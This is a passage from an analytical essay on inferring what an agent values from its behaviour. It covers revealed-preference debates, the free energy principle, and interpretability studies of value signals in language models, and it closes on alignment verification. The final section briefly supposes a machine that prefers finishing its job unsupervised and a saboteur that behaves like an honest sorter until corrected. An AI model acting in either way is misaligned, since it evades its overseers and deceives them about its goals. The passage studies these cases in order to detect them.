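All these methods start with a list of states and then assign values to those states. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that, in people, the list itself already reflects part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?"

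A value function over Masha's options might give meat and dairy the same value. Aronowitz thinks it would then miss how the religious law still shapes which options Masha considers, and so what she ends up eating. Aronowitz describes Masha as ambivalent. The usual view is that Masha has changed her values and should update her habits of thought to match, but Aronowitz thinks Masha could resolve the conflict in either direction.

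Aronowitz accepts, for some artificial agents, the objection that an agent's way of dividing possibilities merely reflects what it values. If a designer builds one robot to trim a maze's hedges and another to find the way out, only the first needs to represent the height of the hedges. The designer can work out the best division for each robot from its reward, the mazes it will face and how much computation each division requires. The division then adds no information about the robot's values beyond what was already in the reward.

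She argues that human divisions have other sources. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when a moving person changed direction, but German speakers did not, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Memory also keeps old divisions in place after a person's goals have changed, partly because reorganising everything at once would take a lot of effort.

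This is good evidence that we cannot derive people's divisions from their current rewards, but weaker evidence that the divisions are themselves a form of valuing. A French speaker who notices turns does not seem to care about turns, so we need a further reason to treat Masha's case differently. One such reason is that she drew the distinction because it once mattered to her.

The engineer would have trouble finding this kind of value in a log. Suppose a machine has separate states for two conditions that it once had to treat differently but now treats alike. The two states would have equal values, so she might well merge them to simplify her table. Clusters of a language model's activations would not help much either, because the analysts choose the cluster boundaries.

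## The charge of circularity

The engineer infers from her log that the machine values state 3. If we ask her why it keeps going to state 3, she can answer that it values being there. But her evidence for this is that it keeps going there, so the explanation seems circular. Inferring value from behaviour can be circular in several ways, and at least one of them is harmless.

### Value on both sides of the equation

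The Bellman equation has value on both sides, and for an optimal agent, the values and the best actions depend on each other. This circularity is no more of a problem than in the equation x = 1 + x/2, which has x on both sides and exactly one solution, x = 2.

Suppose that V and W both solve the equation for an optimal agent, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. Replacing V with W changes the average value of the next state by at most D, so after discounting it changes the worth of each action by at most γD. The value of a state is the worth of its best action, so V and W differ by at most γD in every state. D is therefore at most γD. If γ is below 1, this is possible only if D is zero, so the two solutions are the same.

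As with the soft Bellman equations, we can find the solution by starting from any guess. For the two-state machine, suppose we guess that A is worth 100 and B is worth 0, which makes waiting in A look better than pushing. Putting these numbers into the right-hand side of the equation gives 50 and 26. Repeating the step gives 25 and 20, then 12.5 and 12.25. By the fifth round, pushing looks better than waiting, and the values then settle at the correct 0.5 and 1.5.

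The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the equation for a state with no reward that the machine never leaves is V = V, which every number satisfies. The proof also assumes the rewards are known, but the engineer doesn't know them.

### Value as a name for behaviour

The charge of circularity is more serious if we define value as whatever a system's behaviour tends to increase. If value is log occupancy, "the machine is usually in state 3 because it values state 3 most" means only that it is usually in state 3 because it is usually in state 3. This explains nothing, and we could say the same of the marble in the bowl.

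Economists have argued about a similar problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer choice on the choices themselves instead of on utility. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices and use it to predict other choices. Hardly anyone objects to this technique, but economists dispute the stronger claim that a preference for coffee over tea is nothing more than a tendency to choose coffee when both are available. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) call this view behaviourism and defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real mental states.

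The charge of circularity against behaviourism rests on three premises:

1. A preference is just a pattern of choices.
2. Nothing can explain itself.
3. Economists use preferences to explain choices.

If the first two claims are true, statements such as "she chose coffee because she prefers it" explain nothing, and economists are wrong to think they do. Amartya Sen made a related complaint in 1977. If a person's utility is whatever her choices maximise, an egoist and a devoted altruist both maximise their own utility, provided their choices are consistent.

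Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that preferences should not be defined as choices, because the preferences economists actually use determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If preferences were just choices, we would conclude that Sam prefers wasabi, and we would probably be wrong about what Sam will eat tomorrow. Or suppose Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret that there will be no fair is evidence of a preference that his choice does not show.

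Dietrich and List add that the evidence for a theory differs from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. So an economist can infer preferences entirely from choices without believing that preferences *are* choices. This also answers the simplest complaint against the engineer, because it is legitimate to infer a cause from its effect and then use the cause to explain that effect. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever and explain the fever by the infection. Her explanation has content because an infection has other consequences she can check, such as the result of a blood test. The engineer's explanation also needs other consequences that can be checked.

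### In defence of revealed preference

Behaviourists have replies to the problem of beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Clarke treats "preference" in economics as a technical term, which need not work like the everyday notion of desire. A behaviourist can then count a person's beliefs among the circumstances in which she chooses. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. She proposes that the description include any feature the agent believes an option has, if the agent would choose differently without it. Under this proposal, Sam chose "something that seemed to be avocado", and the preference itself can still be a pattern of choices.

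One objection is that the features that change an agent's choices are just the features she cares about, so Thoma's rule implicitly uses information about her motives. This may be true, but a behaviourist could discover these features by varying them and watching what the agent does. However, this requires knowing what the agent would do in many situations besides the ones on record.

Kate Vredenburgh questions the charge of self-explanation more directly. Her *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) relies on a different account of explanation, in which we explain facts by fitting many of them into a few patterns. Citing a preference can then explain a choice by showing that it fits with the agent's other choices. Her *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024) argues that behavioural preferences can also give causal explanations under certain conditions, including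 that many different internal mechanisms could produce the same preference and that the environment is an important cause of the behaviour.

The causal claim is harder to defend when one choice is supposed to explain another. Someone who chooses coffee over tea will normally also choose a 50 per cent chance of coffee over a 50 per cent chance of tea. If we grabbed her hand and made it take the tea, she would presumably still choose the chance of coffee, because whatever produced both choices would be unchanged. Her first choice therefore did not cause the second.

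Unification seems more promising for a transition matrix, because we can check whether fewer numbers reproduce its probabilities. With a known baseline, an LMDP reproduces the four free probabilities of the three-state machine from two differences in value, so it summarises the machine's behaviour. The log-probability reward needs a separate number for each of the four probabilities, so it does not unify them. Log occupancy uses only two numbers, but they do not determine the matrix.

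### The free energy principle as a tautology

Critics have made the same charge against the free energy principle, the source of the log-occupancy definition of value. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* criticizes it as "rebranding tautology as insight". Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, also calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, and notes that its supporters agree.

Byrnes argues that being a tautology is not enough to condemn the free energy principle, because every mathematical theorem is a tautology in this sense. Noether's theorem, for example, shows that each symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity, and a physicist who tried to avoid the theorem would end up proving it again in the course of ordinary work. Byrnes doesn't think the free energy principle is useful in this way. Every specific claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms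 is easier to discuss without it.

Byrnes's main example is a thermostat, which we can describe as predicting a constant temperature and switching on the heater to make the prediction come true. But suppose the spring is a little sticky, or the heater starts only when two thermostats both call for it. Engineers who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller can easily work out what will happen. Byrnes bets that someone who thinks of it as making predictions would find this very hard.

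*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* compares the principle to others in physics. Researchers use such a principle to derive a model of a particular system, and they test the model rather than the principle. The reply cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected living neurons in a dish to the video game Pong. The neurons received predictable signals when they hit the ball and unpredictable ones when they missed, and within five minutes they seemed to be learning to play.

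That experiment could have failed, so it was a real test, but it tested active inference, a theory of how agents choose actions using beliefs about the future. According to the reply, active inference is better treated as inspired by the free energy principle than as derived from it. The neurons' success is therefore evidence for active inference, but only weak evidence for the principle.

Byrnes later added that we can expect something without wanting it and want something without expecting it, an objection that matters more for inferring value. A commuter may expect a traffic jam every morning and hate it. The reply, which came earlier, treats goals as beliefs about the future, and so seems to equate wanting with expecting, which Byrnes rejects. The engineer also needs the distinction to tell a machine that seeks state 3 from one that is stuck there.

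The principle's supporters have become more modest about what it implies. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, describe a central rewriting step as "seemingly vacuous", though fruitful. They also call the inference attributed to an object a useful "explanatory fiction", because the object need not literally perform that inference. In their account, nobody can observe the internal states directly, so we can tell any story about them that fits the observable evidence. The engineer can observe her machine's internal states, so she has less freedom to choose the story.

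*Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) suggests judging an untestable principle by the discoveries it leads to. This is a fair standard for a research programme, but a claim about what a particular machine values should also be falsifiable.

### Assuming that the agent is rational

The reasoning is also circular if we use behaviour to infer what an agent wants, but need to know what it wants to judge how rational its behaviour is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens if we assume nothing about the agent's rationality. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward such that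 p(R) = π.

Any reward will do. Whatever R we pick, we can pair it with a planner that returns π for every reward, and the proof needs nothing more. Here are three explanations of a two-state machine that always pushes in state A:

| Planner | Reward for pushing | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
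| Pushes whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 |

The agent could be perfectly rational, it could do the opposite of what it wants every time, or it could want nothing. Watching it in more environments helped with potential shaping but may not help here, because each explanation can fit whatever the agent does. This is dangerous for anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, the result under some possible reward will fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

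Choosing the simplest explanation does little to separate the three pairs in the table, because all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code.

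Simplicity also fails to tell a reward from its opposite. Given any planner and reward, we can put a minus sign in front of the reward and have the planner reverse the sign again before using it. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, because we could always invent one in which our favourite explanation is a single character.)

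Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would consider correct is much more complicated than these. A correct account of a person would have to specify all her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that the planner and the reward together contain more information than the policy, so the policy cannot determine them. It also says that we could deduce the reward if we knew the planner as well as the policy, but this is too optimistic, since potential shaping leaves the reward undetermined even when we know that the agent is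 soft-optimal.

### How much the theorem rules out

The unproved part of the argument is open to doubt. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain her actual planner and reward, because they produced the behaviour. The contrived explanations would then be slightly longer, since each would contain that program and a few extra lines. The same problem seems to arise in physics. We could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and let the laws of nature do nothing, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws.

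This is a good objection, but it assumes that the shortest program divides neatly into something like a planner and a reward, and brains may not divide that way. About two bits of information would rule out the three contrived explanations, but others nearly as contrived would take their place. The problem of the minus signs also remains. A strict preference for short programs would favour the version with fewer minus signs, but which version has fewer may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising.

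We could also ask why we need to separate the planner from the reward, since the policy alone is enough to predict behaviour. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* answers that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and knowing their policy is not enough to do that. For example, someone who wants to help a chess player win needs to know which of her moves were mistakes.

People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic case, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let an algorithm make sense of everything people have written about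 the subject. In the pessimistic case, the algorithm needs to understand preferences before it can use this material. His example is a remark attributed to Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn about human preferences from this remark, a reader has to judge whether Herodotus meant it literally and whether he was biased, which takes some prior understanding of beliefs and preferences.

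### What would break the circle

An inferred value function has empirical content if evidence could show it to be wrong. The log of transitions can provide that evidence if the method rules out some transition matrices. An LMDP with a known baseline rules some out, but one whose baseline is fitted to the same log can fit any matrix. Passing such a test is only moderate evidence of value, because a language model that produces some words more often than others and tends to follow a word with similar ones would also pass, given a suitable baseline.

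Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a stronger test. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep calm. If we have seen her only on ordinary days, "she always prefers coffee" fits everything we have observed but is false. *Conditional revealed preference* argues that a claim about someone's real values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, such as when she has different information.

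The engineer can create such a situation by blocking her machine's move from state 2 to state 3. We have already worked out what the LMDP predicts for this block with her baseline. Repeating the calculation with two other baselines gives different predictions:

| Assumed baseline | Best state, according to the log | Predicted rate of leaving state 1 after the block |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | State 3 | 58% |
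| Her colleague's | State 1 | 77% |
| The log itself | None | 67% |

All three perfectly fit the original log, in which the machine leaves state 1 on 67 per cent of its visits. Their predictions differ after the block, even though the engineer has changed nothing in state 1. If the machine moves to state 2 partly because state 2 leads to state 3, it should make that move less often when the way to state 3 is closed. With a marble, there is no such reason to expect that blocking the far end of a path will change what happens at the start.

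The prediction depends on the block changing the baseline. If the block only removes an option and leaves the penalties on the others unchanged, the prediction is 50 per cent under all three assumptions. The machine also has to detect the block and have time to adapt. If it still leaves state 1 on 67 per cent of its visits, it may have no preference between the states, or it may not have detected the block.

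An intervention can also change what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch may have changed the agent's goal, or it may have made the agent malfunction while the agent still wants to press the first button. We know the agent's algorithm completely, but we cannot tell from it which description is right.

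The methods differ in how far they can escape the circle:

| Method | Could the log refute it? | Can it predict the effects of a change? | What it needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Bellman, any reward allowed | No | Only some, such as removing an action | Actions and their effects |
| Soft Bellman, reward depends only on the state | Yes | Yes, if the reward is identifiable | Actions and their effects |
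| LMDP, known baseline | Yes | Yes | The baseline |
| LMDP, baseline fitted to the log | No | Yes, but each baseline gives its own answer | Nothing |
| Log occupancy | No | No | Nothing |
| Implicit reward of a fine-tuned language model | No | Partly | The model before fine-tuning |
| Inverse rational control | Yes | Yes | Actions, and a list of possible beliefs and rewards |

If a method makes a definite prediction about the effect of a change, we can test it by making the change. But no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a machine that seeks state 3 from one that wants to avoid that state and always does the opposite of what it wants, because the two always behave identically. For most purposes we can adopt the convention that a machine wants what it reliably brings about. That convention is less safe for people, who sometimes reliably bring about things they don't want, and it may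 be unsafe for other complicated agents too.

Evidence about the mechanism could help here, if we found a part of the machine that represents how good each state is and showed that the machine uses it to choose. Even complete source code would need some interpretation, since nothing in it has to be labelled "preferences". We would need to say what counts as a preference, for example something that changes more slowly than beliefs and affects behaviour through a comparison between options. Researchers could then look for a part that fits this description and change it to see whether the machine's choices change as predicted.

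## Value estimates taken from inside trained networks

When a language model's weights are public, researchers can record all of its activations, change some of them, and run the model again. This lets them look for evidence about its mechanism that behaviour alone cannot provide.

### A value function for a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, fitted a value function to the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid maze. The model had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, its prompt showed the whole grid as text and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs, with a total of 3,194 decisions.

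A state consists of the agent's square, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. For each state i, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the times it was in that state. They assumed that the value g(i) of the state is a weighted sum of these averages, φ(i):

g(i) = θ·φ(i).

They then looked for the weights θ that made the model's moves most probable, assuming it chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(g(j)), where j is the state the move leads to. This is the soft choice rule for deterministic moves and a reward that depends only on the state. The method compares only states that are one move away, so Okcu and colleagues call it one-step inverse reinforcement learning. It needs no discount factor or temperature because g stands for γV/τ as a whole.

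They fitted one value function to the moves the model made when forced to answer immediately, and another to the moves it made after reasoning. On states left out of the fitting, the first predicted 29.2 per cent of moves and the second 45.2 per cent. Random guessing among the four available moves would get 25 per cent.

Even the second figure is fairly low. In another part of the study, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for a move, and 76.7 per cent of these moves were on a shortest route. An observer who ignored the activations and assumed that the model was heading for the goal might therefore have predicted its moves better, although she would sometimes have had to guess between equally short routes.

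As a check, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value function to the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest route. This raised the accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent in a four-room maze. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ordering of the states than the model's moves do.

The difference in accuracy may mainly show that the planner, unlike the model, is consistent. A perfect planner's moves always fit some value function, such as minus the distance to the goal. In the main maze, φ has 8,640 numbers for each of only 142 states, so a weighted sum can give the states almost any values. Testing on left-out states does not prevent this, because the predictions depend on the values of neighbouring states, and most of those also border states used in the fitting.

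### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues also investigated why the model makes bad moves. It might represent its location incorrectly, or it might represent its situation correctly but still choose a bad move. To estimate what the model represents, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on its activations to predict the agent's square, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

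The *belief–action gap* combines these beliefs with the fitted values. It is the expected value of the best move, given the beliefs, minus the expected value of the move that the model made. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.7 to square X and 0.3 to square Y, and the moves lead to states with these values:

| | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| From X | 2 | 0 |
| From Y | 0 | 3 |

Moving up is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, and moving right is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the model moves right, the gap between its move and the best one is 0.5. An agent that knew its square could expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, which is 0.9 more than the best move without that knowledge. Okcu and colleagues call this difference the value of perfect information. Adding it to the gap gives the total expected loss, here 1.4.

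These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell even though the probes became less accurate. After reasoning, their accuracy on new states fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent for the exact square and from 100 to 89.5 per cent for the key. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its estimate of the state more precise.

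However, a vaguer belief can reduce the gap by itself. If the probe in the example had given each square a probability of 0.5, moving right would have been worth 1.5 and moving up only 1, so the same move would have had no gap. In the study, about half of the fall in the gap was offset by a rise in the value of perfect information. On states that the probes had not seen in training, the total expected loss fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

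The measure is also partly circular, because the values come from the same moves that the gap is meant to evaluate. A value function that fits the moves better will usually produce a smaller gap, and the fit was better after reasoning.

In three decisions, the model tried to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked. This is more direct evidence that the model sometimes fails to use information it has. But the researchers picked these cases because they were failures, and they asked about the wall separately, so the model may not have retrieved that information when it chose its move.

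### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a value function that a language model might already compute. Each state is the text of a question and the answer so far. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong, with almost no discounting. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will answer the question correctly.

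They trained a probe to estimate this probability from the activations in one layer. The training method, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate toward the estimate at the next step, and the last one toward the actual reward. They then removed the probe's inputs in order, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe worked about as well with less than 1 per cent of the inputs, and they call the ones that remained *value neurons*. (A neuron here is one number in the list that a layer passes on.)

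They scored the probe by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and measuring how often the probe gave the first a higher value. Guessing would score 0.5. Before the model started its answer, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the models it scored higher than the value neurons on both sets. The early estimate is quite rough, and may partly reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

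Xu and colleagues also looked for an equivalent of the brain's dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer several times from every paragraph break. If the model succeeded 30 per cent of the time from the break before a paragraph and 80 per cent from the break after it, the prediction error for that paragraph was about 0.5. A probe could again predict these errors from a small share of the neurons, but only weakly. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3.

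These predictions still helped choose what to write next. Three models each wrote four candidate continuations at every paragraph break, and the best layer's probe picked one. Their average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random picks and 63.5 per cent for picks based on the implicit reward from fine-tuning. An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), reported temporal-difference learning inside Llama 3 70B as the model learned reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in its prompt.

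### Expecting success and preferring it

Value neurons predict whether the model will answer correctly, but that does not imply that it prefers correct answers. Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the reward. They could have used the same method to look for neurons that predict whether an answer will contain a prime number, and finding some would not show that the model values prime numbers.

A comparison with an earlier version of the model supports this distinction. Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. When they compared the top 1 per cent of neurons in the original model with the top 1 per cent in each of the other two, 28 to 29 per cent of the combined set appeared in both, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. So the original model seems to have had some estimate of success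 before it was trained with these rewards. Such an estimate would help it to predict text, because a confused solution tends to continue differently from a sound one.

To show a preference, we need evidence that the estimate affects the model's behavior in a way that makes success more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to providing that evidence. The study trained several language models in a maze with no obvious meaning, then extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished paths. Adding the punishment direction during unrelated tasks made the models refuse, express uncertainty, backtrack excessively and describe themselves negatively. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects.

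The paper interprets these directions as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and presents evidence that the estimate existed before the maze training. We would expect backtracking from a system that wants to succeed and thinks it is failing. But people also backtrack in writing when they notice they are going wrong, so a model that had only learned to continue text might do the same, even if it did not care about the result.

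### From values back to dynamics

Other researchers have asked the opposite of the engineer's question, whether a value function reveals the transition probabilities. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, starts with the Bellman equation for actions with certain outcomes. If action a leads from state i to state j, then Q(i,a) = r(i,a) + γV(j), and therefore

V(j) = [Q(i,a) − r(i,a)]/γ.

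If we know the reward and the discount factor, we can calculate the value of the next state. If no two states have the same value, we then know which state comes next.

For the agent with the shaped reward and the working switch, for example, pressing the switch in state A has an action value of 6.24 and an immediate reward of 1.8. Subtracting the reward and dividing by γ = 0.9 gives 4.93, which is the value of state B, so the switch leads to B. The indifferent agent values both states at 6.93, so we cannot use the same calculation to find where its switch leads.

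Adamczyk proves that we can still identify every next state when the values contain errors, as long as the errors are smaller than δ/(2/γ + 2), where δ is the smallest difference between the values of any two states. With γ close to 1, this limit is about a quarter of δ. In a 5-by-5 grid with random rewards, the method identified every next state correctly when the values were precise.

When actions have random outcomes, one value function is usually not enough. Suppose the three states are worth 0, 0.69 and 1.39, as the engineer inferred for her machine, and the next state has an expected value of 0.69. The machine might be certain to stay in state 2, or equally likely to go to state 1 or state 3.

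Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, solve this problem with agents that have learned values for several goals. Each goal g has its own known reward, which the agent receives on arrival, and gives one equation for the same unknown probabilities:

Q_g(i,a) = Σⱼ T(j|i,a) [r_g(j) + γV_g(j)].

With as many goals as states, these equations have a unique solution for almost any choice of rewards. If we know that an action can lead to only N particular states, N − 1 goals are enough. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, a single goal is almost always enough. But values for one goal under many policies or discount factors can't generally replace values for several goals. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct worlds whose dynamics we can't work out from such values.

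The P-learning algorithm starts with a guess at the dynamics and adjusts it until the agent's values satisfy the Bellman equation. It was tested on a simulated two-joint arm whose controller had learned to reach four fingertip positions. The controller's value estimates were poor, with a squared error of 0.57 relative to the variation in the true values, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012 on the same kind of scale. One likely reason is that the method depends on how estimates for successive states relate to each other, which can be nearly right even when their overall level is wrong. With γ = 0.99, for example, an inconsistency of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the value estimate.

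The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were nearly optimal in the real simulator, even when the goal was a particular joint velocity, although the original controller had learned only about positions. In a second task, which involved a car in a valley, they compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This shows that agents with different goals can contain similar information about the world, but the error that both models share may come from the recovery method.

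A value function can therefore contain detailed information about how the world works, mixed with information about rewards. If an agent's value for a state changes, the agent may want something different, or it may have learned that the state leads somewhere else.

These results do not solve the engineer's problem, because they need both the values and the reward. We saw that any value function can fit the same behaviour, but each one requires a different reward. So if she could measure V independently inside her machine, and knew γ, she could put both into the Bellman equation with her log and work out the reward of each state.

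This equation can reveal what the machine is trying to obtain only if V is the machine's own estimate of it. Xu and colleagues' probe does not qualify, because they trained it on a reward for correct answers. Putting its estimates into the equation would, at best, recover that reward.

### Transitions between activations

Okcu and colleagues used activations to describe the states, but they fitted their values to the model's moves in the maze. The transitions were between squares, and the researchers knew them exactly. Xu and colleagues trained their probes on whether answers were correct. Song and colleagues fitted a potential to transitions between a model's outputs. None of these studies fits a value function to transitions between patterns of activations, which is what the engineer wants to do. The method for recurrent networks described earlier derives a reward from a network's own dynamics,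 but that work did not involve language models.

Okcu and colleagues collected data that someone could use for such a study. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and grouped the sentences into 12 clusters. The clusters' frequencies changed around the point where the model settled on a move, typically halfway through its reasoning. One cluster contained 14.0 per cent of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9 per cent of sentences at similar positions elsewhere in the same reasoning.

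The next step would be to count the transitions between clusters and divide by the probabilities from an earlier version of the model. With 12 clusters, the data could easily refute an LMDP. Even if an LMDP fitted, a high value might only mean that a cluster usually comes late. If a model reads the maze, then works out a route, then answers, answering would seem to have a high value, much as state 3 does in the three-state machine.

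### Decoding a value and changing it

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. For example, the activations might contain the length of the question only because the question was part of the input. To find out whether a quantity affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

Okcu and colleagues used activations from the last 12 tokens before the model answered to predict how strongly it favoured one move over the others. The rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from length. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as for a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations on those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

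Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to it at least 90 per cent of the time, except when it had already given its eventual move a probability of 95 per cent or more. In those cases, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time.

Okcu and colleagues point out that the weak effect of their edits does not prove that the model does not use the information, since it might, for instance, use copies in other layers. The edits also did not test the fitted value function, because the directions they added represented moves, not values. The model could hardly use that function directly to choose a move, because the function requires activations from the next state, which the model reaches only after moving.

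Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent, and zeroing neurons chosen by a standard method for finding important ones reduced it only to 65.8 per cent. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one set of questions and fell by 3.0 on another.

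This is good evidence that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that they matter because they represent value. The same neurons may carry other information that the model needs to solve problems. Factual recall is also a weak comparison, because small errors accumulate over a long solution. Damage that spoils 2 per cent of steps would spoil more than half of 40-step solutions, but only 2 per cent of one-step answers. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They note that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and that training the probe on different answers may change which neurons are selected. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but do not give its results.

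A better test would change the value estimate without damaging the rest of the computation. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) took a step towards such a test with a model that had to choose between options involving pain or pleasure. The experiment moved the model's activations along a direction for how good or bad something is, and this changed how strongly the model favoured one option over another. The paper calls for stricter tests and wider replication.

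Such experiments could also test a more exact prediction of the soft choice rule. If a network chooses by comparing values, raising one option's value by τ log 2 should double its odds against every other option and leave the odds among the others unchanged.

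## What derived values would show about alignment

Suppose the engineer's value function fits the log, predicts what happens after a block, and matches a quantity inside the machine that affects the machine's choices. The owner now wants to let the machine run unsupervised, so he mainly wants to know what it will do in situations nobody has recorded.

*Alignment verification* means getting evidence that a system will act on acceptable values in untested conditions. A value function looks useful for this because values ought to carry over to new conditions. A driver who wants to avoid hitting people presumably still wants this on roads she has never seen.

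### From a value function to a safety claim

To get from transition probabilities to the conclusion that a system will act acceptably, we need at least five premises:

1. The recorded states separate the conditions that matter to the system.
2. The assumed baseline, or the restriction on the reward, is correct.
3. Given those assumptions, the data determine the value function.
4. We know what each state stands for.
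5. The system will keep the same values in deployment, when people use it for real work.

If each of the five premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent.

A wrong list of states can hide what the owner is worried about. Suppose state 3 of the three-state machine means "job finished", but the light covers two conditions, one in which a supervisor is still checking the machine and one in which nobody is. From state 2, an uncontrolled machine would enter each condition 1/8 of the time. The real machine enters the supervised condition 1/9 of the time and the unsupervised one 3/9 of the time. The total is still 4/9, so the merged state is still worth 0.69 more than state 2. Once we separate the two conditions, finishing under supervision is worth no more than state 2, and finishing unsupervised is worth 1.10 more. The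 merged table therefore makes a preference for being unsupervised look like a preference for finishing the job.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. If state 1 is dangerous, the owner would approve the machine on the engineer's account and reject it on her colleague's, even though both accounts fit the same log.

The third premise, that the data determine the value function, is stronger than the owner needs. Even when the conditions for identifiability fail, he can be satisfied if every value function compatible with the evidence is acceptable.

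The meaning of the states matters because we could also interpret the parcel sorter as a saboteur that misunderstands its scanner. Such a saboteur would behave like an honest sorter until somebody corrected its misunderstanding.

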